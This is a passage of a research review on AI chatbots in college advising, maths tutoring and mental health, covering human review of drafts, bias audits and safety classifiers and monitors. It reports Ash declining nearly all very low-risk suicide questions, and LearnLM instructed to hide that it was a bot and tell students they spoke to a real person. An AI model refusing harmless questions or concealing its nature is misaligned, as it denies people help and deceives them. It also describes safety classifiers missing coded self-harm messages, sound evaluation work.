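A chatbot for coursework also helped students only in the courses it covered. *Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot in two large online courses at Georgia State, one in American government and one in microeconomics. The chatbot texted students two or three times a week about assignments, and they could ask it questions at any hour. Students with the chatbot were 4 percentage points more likely to earn an A or a B. In microeconomics, women's final grades rose by 7 points and men's didn't change. Students with the chatbot did no better in their other courses that semester or in the semester after.

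Here too, a person supported the chatbot. The course's teaching assistant replied when the chatbot had no suitable answer and helped keep the grade information up to date, so that a student with a missing assignment got a different text from one who was on schedule. Meyer and colleagues think this made students trust the chatbot more. If so, a human can contribute a lot to a service without approving each message.

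None of these trials tested a language model that writes its own advice. This gap is important because 46% of the high school students in EAB's *New survey of 5,000+ teens finds AI has growing influence* (2026) already use tools such as ChatGPT in their college search. Language models can answer far more kinds of questions than Pounce could, which might make them more helpful. They can also invent a scholarship, while Pounce could offer a fake one only if a person had put it in its collection of answers.

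### Tests of accuracy

*Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland* (Kartholy, Panchal and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot for engineering students. The researchers gave a language model from the French company Mistral information from the university's websites about its engineering programs. They asked the chatbot 75 questions and scored its answers from 1 to 10. The average accuracy score was 9.09, and it rose to 9.76 after they lowered the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words.

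These are excellent scores, but the people who built the chatbot awarded them. They knew its purpose and had reason to hope it would do well, which Kartholy and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias. The scores also reflect only expert evaluation, since no students used the chatbot in the test.

An answer can also get a middling average score despite a serious mistake. In the first round, someone excited about studying biomedical engineering at Maryland asked what to take in the first semester. The chatbot wrongly replied that the university had no dedicated biomedical engineering program. The researchers gave this answer 3 for accuracy, 7 for relevance and 8 for personalization, an average of 6. The answer is worth much less than 6 out of 10 to the student, because she might cross the university off her list. In EAB's survey, 18% of students said they had ruled out a college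 because of AI-generated search results.

An engineering advisor at Maryland would have caught this mistake instantly, but a reviewer at a national service covering thousands of colleges might miss it because the answer sounds carefully checked.

In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) warns about specialized advisors in general. He wanted to build one for students planning to study abroad, using equipment that a poorly funded college could get for free. He had no real advising conversations, so he used Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, to generate 2,676 artificial ones. He then further trained a small Mistral model on 2,274 of them.

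The training made the model worse. Hosen gave 50 new questions to the specialized model and the original, and a different language model compared the answers without knowing which was which. It rated the original model's answer better 46% of the time and the specialized model's better 18% of the time. Hosen also checked answers on sensitive topics such as admissions, scholarships and healthcare against reliable sources, and found four confident factual errors from the specialized model and none from the original on the same questions.

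All four errors were already in the invented conversations. In a sample of 40 training answers, Hosen estimated that 28% to 40% contained a factual error. The sample was small and had a single judge, so the true share could be well outside that range. The errors had passed every automatic check in his process. The checks confirmed that each conversation had the right format and wasn't a duplicate, but none compared its claims with a university's website. Some of the invented questions were impossible to answer properly, such as one about a nonexistent master's degree in data science at Harvard Medical School.

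The training appeared to work by one common measure, because the specialized model's answers resembled the invented ones more closely than the original model's did. The training was meant to produce that resemblance, but it doesn't help a student if the invented answers are wrong. A college that buys a specialized advisor should therefore ask who checked the facts in its training material. This human review happens once, before any student asks a question, and could prevent the same error from reaching thousands of people.

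Automatic scores can also penalize tailored advice. In *The Personalization Paradox*, Movidi and Russell (2025) tested AiVisor, an advising chatbot from the University of West Florida, on 12 real questions in ten setups, some of which gave the chatbot information about the student. Personalization improved the measured quality of its reasoning but made its answers less similar to the reference answers, which lowered their scores. Movidi and Russell attribute this drop to the scoring method. For example, if the reference answer says that students need 120 credits to graduate, a chatbot that tells a student she has 90 and needs 30 more has given a better answer that looks less like the reference.

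Earlier tests of such chatbots were also small. Movidi and Russell describe one at the University of Milano-Bicocca that six people tried. They liked talking to it, but it sometimes left out relevant information, gave inaccurate answers or supplied broken links. Another project used 18 questions from a student handbook, and its chatbot could email a human for help. Tests this small can miss a high error rate, since a chatbot that gives one student in ten a wrong answer would still have about a 28% chance (0.9^12) of answering 12 questions in a row correctly.

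### Bias in recommended colleges and majors

Kartholy and colleagues also tested the Maryland chatbot for bias and reported a rate of 0%. They based this figure mainly on a search for certain word patterns, such as a mention of race or gender followed by "typically" or "usually". But they had already instructed the model to avoid those two words. The search would have missed a chatbot that steered every woman away from electrical engineering without using them.

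Only eight of the 75 questions revealed anything about the student's identity. Even if the search could detect every biased answer, finding none among eight would be compatible with a true rate of biased answers as high as 31%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. (This figure uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/8), because the shortcut 3/n is too rough for so few answers.) Kartholy and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss subtle bias.

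A better audit describes the same student several times and changes only one detail. Kartholy and colleagues summarize two such studies from 2024. In one, ChatGPT was more likely to recommend science and technology majors to Hispanic and Asian students than to Black or White students with identical academic records, and Claude recommended colleges with lower SAT scores and salaries to Black students. In the other, even subtle hints about a student's identity changed the prestige and type of colleges that models recommended. The models in these studies are well out of date, and newer ones may do better or worse.

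A student's background can be a fair reason to recommend different colleges. If a student mentions that she is Black because she hopes to attend a historically Black college, a good advisor should take that into account, even though those colleges may have lower average SAT scores than others she could get into. It is more worrying if students who mention their race only in passing get a less ambitious list that they didn't ask for. Family income raises a similar problem. A poorer student may reasonably want cheap colleges, but a chatbot that shows her only those with low list prices could leave out a selective college that would cost her even less after financial aid.

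Having a person review each reply before it is sent offers little protection here. Suppose a draft suggests three decent public universities to a student with good grades. The reviewer approves it because nothing in it is false or unkind. Since she reads one draft at a time, she can't know that the model suggested more selective universities to another student with the same grades. Someone could find the difference in an afternoon by running the same profile through the chatbot a few hundred times, changing only the student's race or the parents' income.

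Students may not object to unfair advice. Kartholy and colleagues describe a study in which more than 200 college students often preferred career recommendations that took their gender into account, although the gender-neutral recommendations were fairer and more accurate. Some rejected careers dominated by the opposite sex even when those careers matched their interests. High satisfaction ratings are therefore poor evidence that a college advisor is fair.

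### Advising chatbots in use

Some advising chatbots have reached far more students than the trials did. Wyatt, which the nonprofit Benefits Data Trust designed in 2019, answers students' texts about financial aid at any hour. Herschander (2024) reported in *A.I. is the Future of Work. That Doesn't Have to Be Bad* that it had helped more than 30,000 high school students complete their federal aid applications on time. Many of them would have done so anyway. If Wyatt raised the filing rate by 3 percentage points, as Georgia State's chatbot did, about 900 out of 30,000 students filed because of it.

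Washington State has offered a similar texting service, OtterBot, to high school seniors from low-income households since 2019. A state agency designed it mainly for students in a program that promises early on to give them financial aid. MDRC's *Improving a Chatbot to Increase Financial Aid Applications* describes a project to make the service work better.

Newer services run on generative AI. The nonprofit CareerVillage built its career advisor, Coach, with help from 20 other nonprofits and educational institutions, and had a full version ready to pilot by the summer of 2023. LAist reports that high schools and colleges have since started to include Coach in their advising. The University of Florida's nursing college has a special version that can tell a student what a particular nursing job pays in a particular county. The dean calls it a supplement to the college's human advisors, who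 are better at judging a student's social skills or what kind of hospital would suit her.

Jon Siapno began a charter school chatbot during the pandemic. Its most enthusiastic early users were ninth and tenth graders at Making Waves Academy who couldn't get appointments with counselors, who were busy with seniors. These students were getting little human advice that the chatbot could replace. Even so, the foundation behind the chatbot told LAist that it was retiring the tool because it now wanted to use technology to help young people build relationships as well as get answers.

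Julia Freeland Fisher, who studies education at the Clayton Christensen Institute, gives the main argument for that decision. People often find jobs and other opportunities through acquaintances, and a brief talk with a counselor can start such a connection. A student who asks a chatbot instead may get an equally good answer without meeting anyone who could later recommend her for an internship. Freeland Fisher wants schools to consider this lost chance to make connections, but she doesn't want them to stop using chatbots.

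Marcus Strother, who runs a mentoring organization in California, replies that many young people, especially those of color in poor areas, never get to meet such people. He thinks Coach is far better than nothing for them. Both could be right, since a chatbot might help a student who has no counselor and slightly harm one who would otherwise have seen a counselor. Having a reviewer approve the chatbot's drafts would not address Freeland Fisher's concern, because the student would never meet the reviewer.

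### A wrong deadline

Suppose a college gives its own grants, worth $4,000 a year, only to students who file the FAFSA by February 1. In November a high school senior asks a chatbot when the form is due. It tells her March 1, the college's deadline the year before. This example is invented, but the mistake is easy to make because colleges set their own deadlines and sometimes change them.

| Date | What the student sees | What the chatbot's staff see |
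|---|---|---|
| November 10 | A clear, friendly answer with a date | A question, an answer and a "thank you" |
| February 1 | Nothing unusual | Nothing |
| February 20 | A confirmation that her FAFSA has gone through | Nothing |
| April 5 | An offer with federal aid but no grant from the college | Nothing |
| May 1 | A bill she can't afford, so she chooses another college | Nothing |

The student has no reason to suspect a mistake. The federal government accepts the FAFSA long after most colleges' deadlines, so her form goes through normally. The college's offer lists only the aid she is getting, not the grant she missed. She may conclude that her parents earn too much or that the college is expensive.

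The people who run the chatbot have no reason to suspect a mistake either. The conversation contains no sign of distress and ends with a satisfied student. The chatbot answered the question, so it didn't pass it to a counselor. The college's aid office knows her form was late, but many forms are, and it doesn't know what the chatbot told her in November.

Suppose 400 students get the same answer, and 60 of them file late because of it. Those 60 students lose a total of $240,000 in the first year. If one in 20 of them complains, the aid office receives three complaints over several months, and they look like ordinary excuses for missing a deadline.

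A human reviewer would have prevented all this by looking up the date, but one who had worked with the March deadline for years and trusted her memory would have approved the same mistake 400 times. Staff who test the chatbot could also miss the mistake, because a language model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. If it gives the wrong date one time in five, a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of getting the right date, and would have to ask 14 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake.

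But the student asked her question 83 days before the real deadline. If someone checks the chatbot's dates against the college's website in December and finds the mistake, the service can text all 400 students, and nearly all of them can still file on time. To do this, the service has to keep the students' phone numbers and a record of what it told each of them. A chatbot with access to the college's records, as Pounce had at Georgia State, could also identify students who haven't filed by late January. A student who asked a general-purpose chatbot would probably never get a correction, because its maker doesn't know which college she applied to or whether she has sent the form.

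## Studies in which a human checks each message before it is sent

A reviewer would have caught the wrong financial aid deadline only by looking up the date. In a few services, people check every message, so researchers can count their changes. The best count comes from mathematics tutoring in British schools, where mistakes are easier to recognize than in therapy.

### What tutors changed in 3,617 drafts

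In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, an online mathematics platform, describe a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools. LearnLM is a language model that Google trained further for teaching. When a student got a question wrong, LearnLM drafted a short chat message, usually a question meant to help the student find the mistake. Before anything was sent, one of 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, approved the draft, edited it or wrote a new one.

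The tutors sent 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged and edited or replaced the other 926. The typical edit altered 59 characters, and most of the smallest edits removed an emoji.

Pacing was the most common reason for an edit (44.3%). LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer, and one tutor described children replying, "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or better suited to the problem, and 19.5% changed its tone. Tutors also liked to greet students they had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions.

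After the trial, the tutors checked the edited drafts for harm and factual errors. They found no harmful drafts and five errors. LearnLM got the highest common factor of 6 and 9 wrong in one draft, misquoted the answer a student had chosen in another, and wrote the word for "triangle" in Chinese characters in a third.

The tutors caught about one factual error in every 720 drafts, but they changed one draft in four. Their most common contribution was recognizing when a bored teenager had had enough.

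### The errors that tutors approved

The five errors are a minimum because the tutors looked for errors only in the drafts they had changed. Any wrong statement a tutor approved went to the student uncounted. In the formula for harmful replies delivered, the count estimates p × c, the share of drafts that were wrong and that a reviewer fixed, but the reviewers' catch rate, c, can't be calculated from it. LearnLM made five errors if the tutors caught them all, but if they caught only one in four, it made 20 and 15 reached students.

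The catch rate wouldn't be very hard to measure. Other tutors could reread a sample of the 2,691 approved drafts. Or the researchers could plant 100 wrong drafts in the queue, with software that stops them from reaching students, and count how many the tutors approve.

The absence of harmful drafts is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if all 3,617 drafts were harmless, the true rate of harmful drafts could still be as high as about 1 in 1,200, based on the rule of three at 95% confidence. LearnLM's task was unusually safe because the platform gave it the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misunderstanding behind it. The Eedi researchers warn that the results may not carry over to subjects such as history or literature, which depend more on interpretation. A college chatbot has a comparable answer key only if someone keeps one up to date, and no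 answer key exists for most of what a therapy patient writes.

### Whether the students learned more

Eedi randomly assigned 91 students to receive prewritten hints after a mistake and 74 to receive tutoring. Each tutoring session was then randomly either with a tutor alone or with LearnLM and a reviewing tutor. The researchers adjusted the results for how well students had done before the trial:

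| Share who succeeded after a mistake | Prewritten hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most interesting because a student could succeed on the first two measures by following a tutor's guidance. On the last measure, students did 5.5 percentage points better with LearnLM than with a tutor alone, but the plausible range is from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The same tutors worked in both kinds of session, and some said they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM, which may have narrowed the gap.

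These are good results for the model and tutor combined, but they don't show what the review contributed, because no student received LearnLM's drafts unreviewed. Without review, students might have learned just as much, or many might have become irritated and quit.

### Why college advisors wanted to answer distressed students themselves

A smaller study describes the same arrangement in college advising. *AdvisorX* (Jiang, Haroon and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot for graduate computer science students at a private American university. The chatbot searches the university's documents and course records, asks the student for any missing details and drafts a reply. An advisor receives the draft with a one-line summary, a list of sources and sometimes a private note about what the chatbot couldn't find. The student sees the reply only after the advisor copies it into the chat.

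Jiang and colleagues tested the system on advisors only. Eight of them, four staff members and four professors, reviewed drafts for the same four prepared questions in interviews of about an hour. They rated the drafts' accuracy at 4.38 out of 5 for the question that the university's documents answered directly, and lower for the other three.

The advisors' ratings of the drafts are opinions, and the professors among them knew the university's detailed policies less well than the staff did. An advisor who doesn't know a rule can only judge whether the draft looks right, unless she checks the source. Some advisors also marked drafts as incorrect for using cautious words such as "may". When the documents didn't contain an answer, advisors wanted the chatbot to decline the question, since a student might misread a guess.

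One of the four questions concerned a student who might fail a course. Most advisors thought the draft was accurate, but they were much less willing to let AdvisorX handle this question (2.88 out of 5) than the one with a direct answer (4.12). One advisor found the tone flat and wanted more urgency. Another would have asked what had gone wrong during the semester before explaining any rules. A third thought that if an answer needed several bullet points, the student's situation was complicated enough for a meeting.

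The advisors also had a reason that better drafts could not address. One professor said that a meeting about courses is sometimes an advisor's only chance to get undergraduates talking. For these advisors, reviewing a message before it is sent is the wrong way to respond to distress, because if a student needs to talk with her advisor, she needs escalation rather than a well-written message.

Jiang and colleagues suggest sending routine answers straight to students and saving advisors' time for the questions advisors want to answer. They cite research that classed 40% of frequent advising questions as requests for information that a university's own resources can provide. But the question about the financial aid deadline is one of these requests, so the plan is safe only if somebody keeps those resources current, which is still far less work than approving the same date in 400 separate messages.

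The advisors disagreed about whether review was worth the effort. One said the chatbot would be "completely useless" to them if even 1% of its answers were wrong, and thought AI was useful only if it answered students directly, with a warning that it might be wrong. Another said the chatbot "didn't help me at all" if every reply needed checking. Five of the eight advisors rated AdvisorX 4 out of 5 for usefulness, and the other three were neutral.

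### When the human is already in the conversation

Tutors who approve LearnLM's drafts are checking messages they didn't write. In other services, a person conducts the conversation and the model only suggests what to write, which should make bad suggestions easier to notice because the person is already following the exchange.

Empower Work, an American nonprofit, offers free coaching by text message to people with serious problems at work, such as bullying or losing a job. Its AI assistant reads the live conversation, suggests replies, finds material in a vetted library and drafts summaries. According to an article by Jaime-Alexis Fowler and Taymar Quezada in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, counselors always reviewed and edited the suggestions and decided what to send. In one case, someone was deciding whether to stay five more years in a bad job to keep medical benefits in retirement.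 The assistant suggested a useful question, and the counselor slowed its pace and put it in her own words.

The designers tried to make it harder for counselors to approve replies carelessly. They offered a few possible replies instead of one, because a new counselor might take a single confidently worded suggestion as the right answer and paste it in. They also removed a box for typing questions to the assistant, partly because a counselor could send a question to the help seeker by mistake. Empower Work is a good example of how to organize review, but Fowler and Quezada, who write from inside the organization, report no control group and no count of bad suggestions that counselors rejected.

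*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomized experiment with 300 volunteers from TalkLife, a platform where people with mental health problems support each other. After brief training in empathy, each volunteer answered ten real posts. Half of the volunteers, chosen at random, could ask a program called HAILEY for advice on their drafts. For example, HAILEY might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!"

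Other TalkLife users who compared the replies found the ones written with HAILEY more empathic 47% of the time and the ones written without it 37% of the time, with the rest tied. On an automatic measure of empathy from 0 to 6, replies scored 1.48 without HAILEY and 1.77 with it. The gain was larger among volunteers who found it hard to write supportive replies, from 1.25 to 1.74.

The people who had written the posts never received these replies, so nobody knows whether the replies would have helped them. Sharma and colleagues also left out posts about suicide and self-harm. They found it reassuring that only 2.6% of the volunteers whose habits they could classify always asked for suggestions and always used them, but this doesn't show whether volunteers would reject a harmful suggestion.

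Suggestions seem to help the weakest writers most. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a large randomized trial by Wang and colleagues, in which AI support helped less experienced and lower-performing tutors more than others. This is awkward for a service that relies on inexperienced reviewers, because in the mammogram experiment inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily misled by bad suggestions.

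Neville (2025), in *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, interviewed volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American text-message crisis service, some of whom used ChatGPT on their own initiative. One asked ChatGPT about a type of problem, picked a point or two from the answer and added their own ideas. Another pasted parts of real conversations into ChatGPT. These volunteers checked every word they sent, but the advice didn't come from the approved material that Crisis Text Line gives its volunteers, and the texters didn't know that an outside company was receiving what they had written.

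### Koko and the dispute over consent

The best-known case of human-checked drafts in mental health is an October 2022 experiment by Koko, a service where people support each other by message. Helpers could generate a reply with GPT-3, then edit, send or reject it. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that about 4,000 people took part and that helpers sent 30,000 messages this way. Koko co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that users rated these messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and that response times halved to well under a minute. Koko still ended the experiment after a few days because Morris thought the messages "felt kind of sterile".

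Morris also wrote that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work". Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* reports that users could often recognize the bot's replies and disliked them once they knew. Morris, however, told Gizmodo that by "people" he had meant himself and his team, and that users had known all along because each message carried a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

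Under Morris's later account, the high ratings came from people who knew about the machine and didn't mind, whereas under the first reading, the ratings held up only while people were unaware of it. Neither article gives ratings from before and after users found out, so Koko is poor evidence of how recipients react.

Other evidence suggests that many people do mind. Neville cites an Australian survey in which about half of respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis service if they knew it relied on automated technology. Recipients may also be unable to tell whether AI wrote a message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* includes a small study in which health professionals correctly identified GPT-3.5's replies to patients 73% of the time, but doctors' replies only 50% of the time, no better than chance.

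Critics also objected to the experiment itself. Koko had no approval from an ethics board and, as a private service outside medicine, didn't need it. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* reports Morris's position that users had consented, and that their consent was unnecessary anyway because they had accepted the standard user agreement. The ethicist Art Caplan thought this was a perfect way to "set back the use of AI in mental health". The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that anyone who departs from standard care should "overly disclose" what they are doing. A note on a message tells the reader that a machine was involved only after she has become part of the experiment. Human review protects her from some bad replies, but it doesn't fix this late disclosure.

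Eedi handled consent better. Its study had an ethics review, and it told students that tutors might use AI. But students couldn't tell which sessions involved LearnLM, which was instructed to hide that it was a bot. The instructions also included a sample reply reminding rude students that they were "speaking to a real person". That was more or less true while a tutor approved each message, but it would be a lie if a company later removed the tutor and kept the instructions.

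### Time, fatigue and growing trust

After the trial, Eedi's researchers also ran an informal test to estimate how much time review takes. Six tutors took part while six colleagues played students and opened a new session every minute, until the tutor asked for help or left someone waiting more than a minute. Tutors working alone could manage 2.3 sessions at once, and tutors reviewing LearnLM's drafts could manage 3.5. But reviewed sessions took longer, 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, so sessions per hour rose only from about 35 to 41.

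If each session contains about eight drafts, a tutor handling 41 sessions an hour has 11 seconds to review each draft. At that speed, the hypothetical service that sends a million replies a week would need about 76 full-time reviewers instead of 208. But drafts in the Eedi trial were usually one line long, and a reply to a suicidal patient should be reviewed for longer than 11 seconds.

The estimated cost per session fell from £1.00 to £0.86 with LearnLM. Of that £0.86, less than half a penny paid for the model and nearly all the rest paid for the human tutor. Dropping the tutor would cut a company's cost per session about 230-fold, so companies will have a financial reason to drop review even if it works well.

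Other services also report mixed results. Empower Work's counselors went from handling about two conversations at once to nearly three, and they shared resources 41% faster. In medicine, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians seldom used AI drafts in live pilots and that time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own messages, so reviewers have more to read.

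People can tire quickly. Sharma and colleagues found that empathy gradually declined during their 30-minute experiment. Their volunteers were writing replies, which is harder than approving them but also less monotonous.

Reviewers also come to trust the AI quickly. After reviewing only four drafts, half of the eight advisors in the AdvisorX study said their concerns had eased. One of Eedi's tutors said she got "to the point of being disappointed" when a session came without AI suggestions. This trust may be deserved, since most of the drafts were good, or it could be the beginning of automation bias. The approval rate can't distinguish the two, because a careless reviewer might approve as many mediocre drafts as a careful reviewer would excellent ones, say 95%. To tell the difference, researchers would have to plant errors or have the drafts read a second time.

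### The missing comparison

None of the studies described here randomly assigned people to reviewed or unreviewed replies from the same model. The LearnLM team's next trial, summarized in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), compared ordinary mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone with lessons that used a teaching feature of Google's Gemini. The students with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, a modest gain. No group received messages that a tutor had approved first, so the trial didn't make this comparison either.

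*StudentBench* (2026) suggests that AI tutoring can work without a reviewer. Among 2,383 people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam, AI tutoring produced learning gains equivalent to those from expert human tutors. One AI tutor cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, too little to cover a human reviewer, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor. If unreviewed AI can match human tutors, review may add little to what the average student learns. But adults studying for the GRE chose to do so, and they may tolerate persistent questions better than 14-year-olds do.

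A tutoring or college advice service could run the missing comparison fairly safely. Reviewers would read every draft as usual and always correct factual errors and anything dangerous. When they wanted to change only the tone or pace, software would randomly send either the original or the edited version. This would test whether the most common edits help students. Detecting a 3-percentage-point difference in how many students solve the next problem would take about 4,000 sessions in each group, and Eedi had 328 reviewed sessions for that measure.

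The same experiment would be harder to justify in therapy. A tutor can usually tell a wrong number from an irritating question, but a therapist who softens a sentence may be preventing harm. None of the services reviewed here employed therapists to check a therapy chatbot's drafts, so the value of that check has not been measured, even as roughly as Eedi measured the value of a tutor's.

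## Studies of automatic safeguards and human follow-up

When a chatbot answers patients directly, software has to do most of the checking that a therapist would do under pre-send review. Staff or relatives may help too, but usually only after the patient has read the reply. Suppose again that a patient writes on Sunday night, "I don't see the point of carrying on with any of this." Several safeguards might affect what happens to her:

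| Safeguard | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Forbid diagnoses, for example, or require a helpline number when someone mentions suicide | Before the reply arrives |
| Classifier | Sorts messages or drafts into safe and dangerous ones | Before, if the reply waits for the result; after, if it reads finished conversations |
| Fixed crisis reply | Replaces the model's reply with text that a person wrote | Before |
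| Switch to a safer model | Gives the conversation to a more cautious model or a script | Before, starting with the message that triggers it |
| Warning to the user | Explains that the chatbot can't replace a professional | Before, usually on the first screen |
| Alert to staff | Asks a person to read the conversation or call the patient | After |
| Notice to a parent or trusted contact | Asks someone close to the patient to check on her | After |

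Fixed replies, switches, alerts and notices usually depend on a classifier, so they tend to fail together. Three independent safeguards that each miss one crisis in ten would all miss the same crisis only once in a thousand. But if the same classifier triggers all three and it misses one crisis in ten, all three will miss that same tenth.

The Sunday message is a hard case because it's worrying but doesn't mention suicide. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review of eleven studies, found that chatbots' assessments roughly matched experts' when the risk was very high or very low. The chatbots consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between.

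### What developers build and what they test

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* covers 21 chatbots from studies published between 2023 and 2025. Developers had further trained 12 of the models on selected material and relied on written instructions for nine, and some chatbots used both. Four chatbots looked up text in a checked library before answering. Five had layered systems of filters, classifiers or rules around the model. One of these bypassed ChatGPT whenever a user brought up suicide or self-harm and sent a scripted reply with crisis lines. Another, Clare, blocked further use of the app after a safety alert and directed the user to crisis services.

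Human follow-up was less common than automatic safeguards. The review names seven chatbots whose staff monitored conversations or at least kept in contact with users. Three studies described no crisis protocol beyond general advice to seek help. California now requires a protocol for companion chatbots.

The review doesn't report how many of these safeguards were tested. It names four chatbots whose replies developers or experts checked before release, and reports that the accuracy of crisis detectors was mostly not examined. Only two studies had a formal process for recording harm, and none defined what would count as harm. One chatbot, HopeBot, responded to simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance.

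According to the review, chatbots with several layers of protection seemed to do better than those with simple instructions. That is plausible, but the chatbots also differed in many other ways. In the closest thing to a direct test, clinicians rated Limbic Care higher with its added layer of software than without it. They rated overall performance and therapeutic alliance, so the ratings don't show how many crises the layer would catch.

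Crisis safeguards don't help the student who asks about the FAFSA. A checked library could, provided someone keeps its dates current. TeaBot, one of the 21 chatbots, declines to answer when its confidence is too low. It uses this rule for a different purpose, but a college chatbot could apply it to questions about deadlines and send the student to the aid office instead.

### ASTRA, a monitor that reads whole conversations

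A reviewer who reads one draft at a time can't see harm that builds up over a conversation. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) tested ASTRA, a program that reads the whole conversation. It runs on a version of GPT-5, separately from the chatbot it monitors, and checks for eight problems, four in the patient's messages and four in the chatbot's.

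Three clinicians wrote 100 conversations for the test, most of them 15 to 60 turns long. They made about half of the problems obvious and half subtle. Two people rated each conversation, and a third settled their disagreements. Compared with these ratings, ASTRA did as follows on five of the problems:

| Problem in the conversation | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has thoughts of self-harm | 100% | 100% |
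| Patient has thoughts of harming others | 94% | 89% |
| Chatbot responds badly to thoughts of self-harm | 74% | 100% |
| Chatbot responds badly to thoughts of harming others | 93% | 93% |
| Chatbot is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 68% | 94% |

ASTRA was better at detecting patients in danger than at detecting bad replies about self-harm. It missed about a quarter of those replies, which is a serious weakness in a substitute for a human reviewer, whose main job is to catch them. The weakness matters less if an alert about the patient brings in a clinician, who can then see how the chatbot responded.

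ASTRA's perfect positive predictive value for self-harm wouldn't last in ordinary use. About a fifth of the test conversations involved self-harm, far more than a chatbot would normally see. ASTRA raised no false alarms in the rest, but the sample was too small to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 5%. If 20 of 10,000 real conversations involved self-harm, a 5% rate would produce about 500 false alarms and a positive predictive value of 4%. The true value could be much higher, but 100 invented conversations aren't enough to establish it.

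### Looking for missed cases in real conversations

Measuring a safeguard's sensitivity in a working service requires reading conversations it did not flag. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Simulations* for Ash, a therapy chatbot from Slingshot AI, where four of the six researchers worked. Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. Its model is meant to respond with a helpline number, and a separate classifier screens for danger.

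The researchers took 20,000 random conversations from September and December 2025 and had a language model judge each one four times. It flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's classifier had already flagged 456 of these. Clinicians read the remaining 344 and confirmed 80 real cases. The classifier had therefore caught at most 85% of the real cases among the 800 conversations (456 out of 536), since some of its own alerts may have been false.

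But Ash's model had given crisis information in 77 of the 80 cases that the classifier missed. Both safeguards failed in the other three, which were all about self-harm without suicidal intent. This is a good argument for independent safeguards. One of the three users wrote afterwards that the urge to cut had gone away after talking to Ash, so a conversation can fail the test and still help the user.

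The judge could have missed cases too, so clinicians read 600 random conversations without knowing its verdicts. They found six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, for a positive predictive value of 55%. Ash had given crisis information in all six cases.

By the rule of three, up to 0.5% of all conversations, or 5,000 in a million, could still contain a crisis that got no such information. Stamatis and colleagues also give a much lower estimate, about 150 to 280 in a million, but it relies on how well the judge did on just six cases. A company could narrow the range by having clinicians read a few thousand more conversations.

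In this audit, Ash succeeded if it gave the user a helpline number or other crisis information. The audit doesn't show whether anyone called. Some danger is also hard to detect from the text. One user had made up a code of shapes and colors for self-harm, and the classifier didn't react to later messages that used only the code. A human reviewer who saw only those messages would probably have missed the danger too.

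Ash is also very cautious with harmless questions. The researchers asked several models 30 questions about suicide. Three versions of GPT-5 always directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. Someone who wants basic information for a school essay or a worried friend may find that frustrating.

### Sona and the people who didn't answer the phone

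Sona, a chatbot for general well-being, has clinicians contact the patient, whereas a helpline number requires the patient to call. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) followed two groups of American adults recruited online, one in April 2026 and one in July.

Everyone filled in the PHQ-9 in the app. Its last question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. Any answer above "not at all" alerted the clinicians and showed the user crisis numbers and a message that someone would be in touch. For the July group, Claude Opus 4.7 also read each conversation after it ended and could raise an alert. Sona's own model had instructions to respond to suicidal thoughts during the conversation and to ask directly about suicide when it detected several indirect signs.

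| | April group | July group |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People with at least one alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26%) |
| Alerts from the questionnaire | 81 | 234 |
| Alerts from conversations | Not used | 50 |
| Median time from alert to first contact attempt | 5.4 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Longest time | 54 minutes | 58 minutes |
| People whom clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

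The groups aren't directly comparable, because everyone in the July group had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. The July times also cover only 91 of the 284 alerts. Still, clinicians evidently responded quickly, but most people didn't answer, which was the bigger problem. Text messages, which the clinicians added in July, accounted for 28 of that group's 98 successful contacts.

Many of the people whom nobody reached kept using the chatbot. Across the two groups, 103 of them had a total of 990 more conversations with Sona after their alerts, with no human involved, even though the software had identified them as possibly suicidal.

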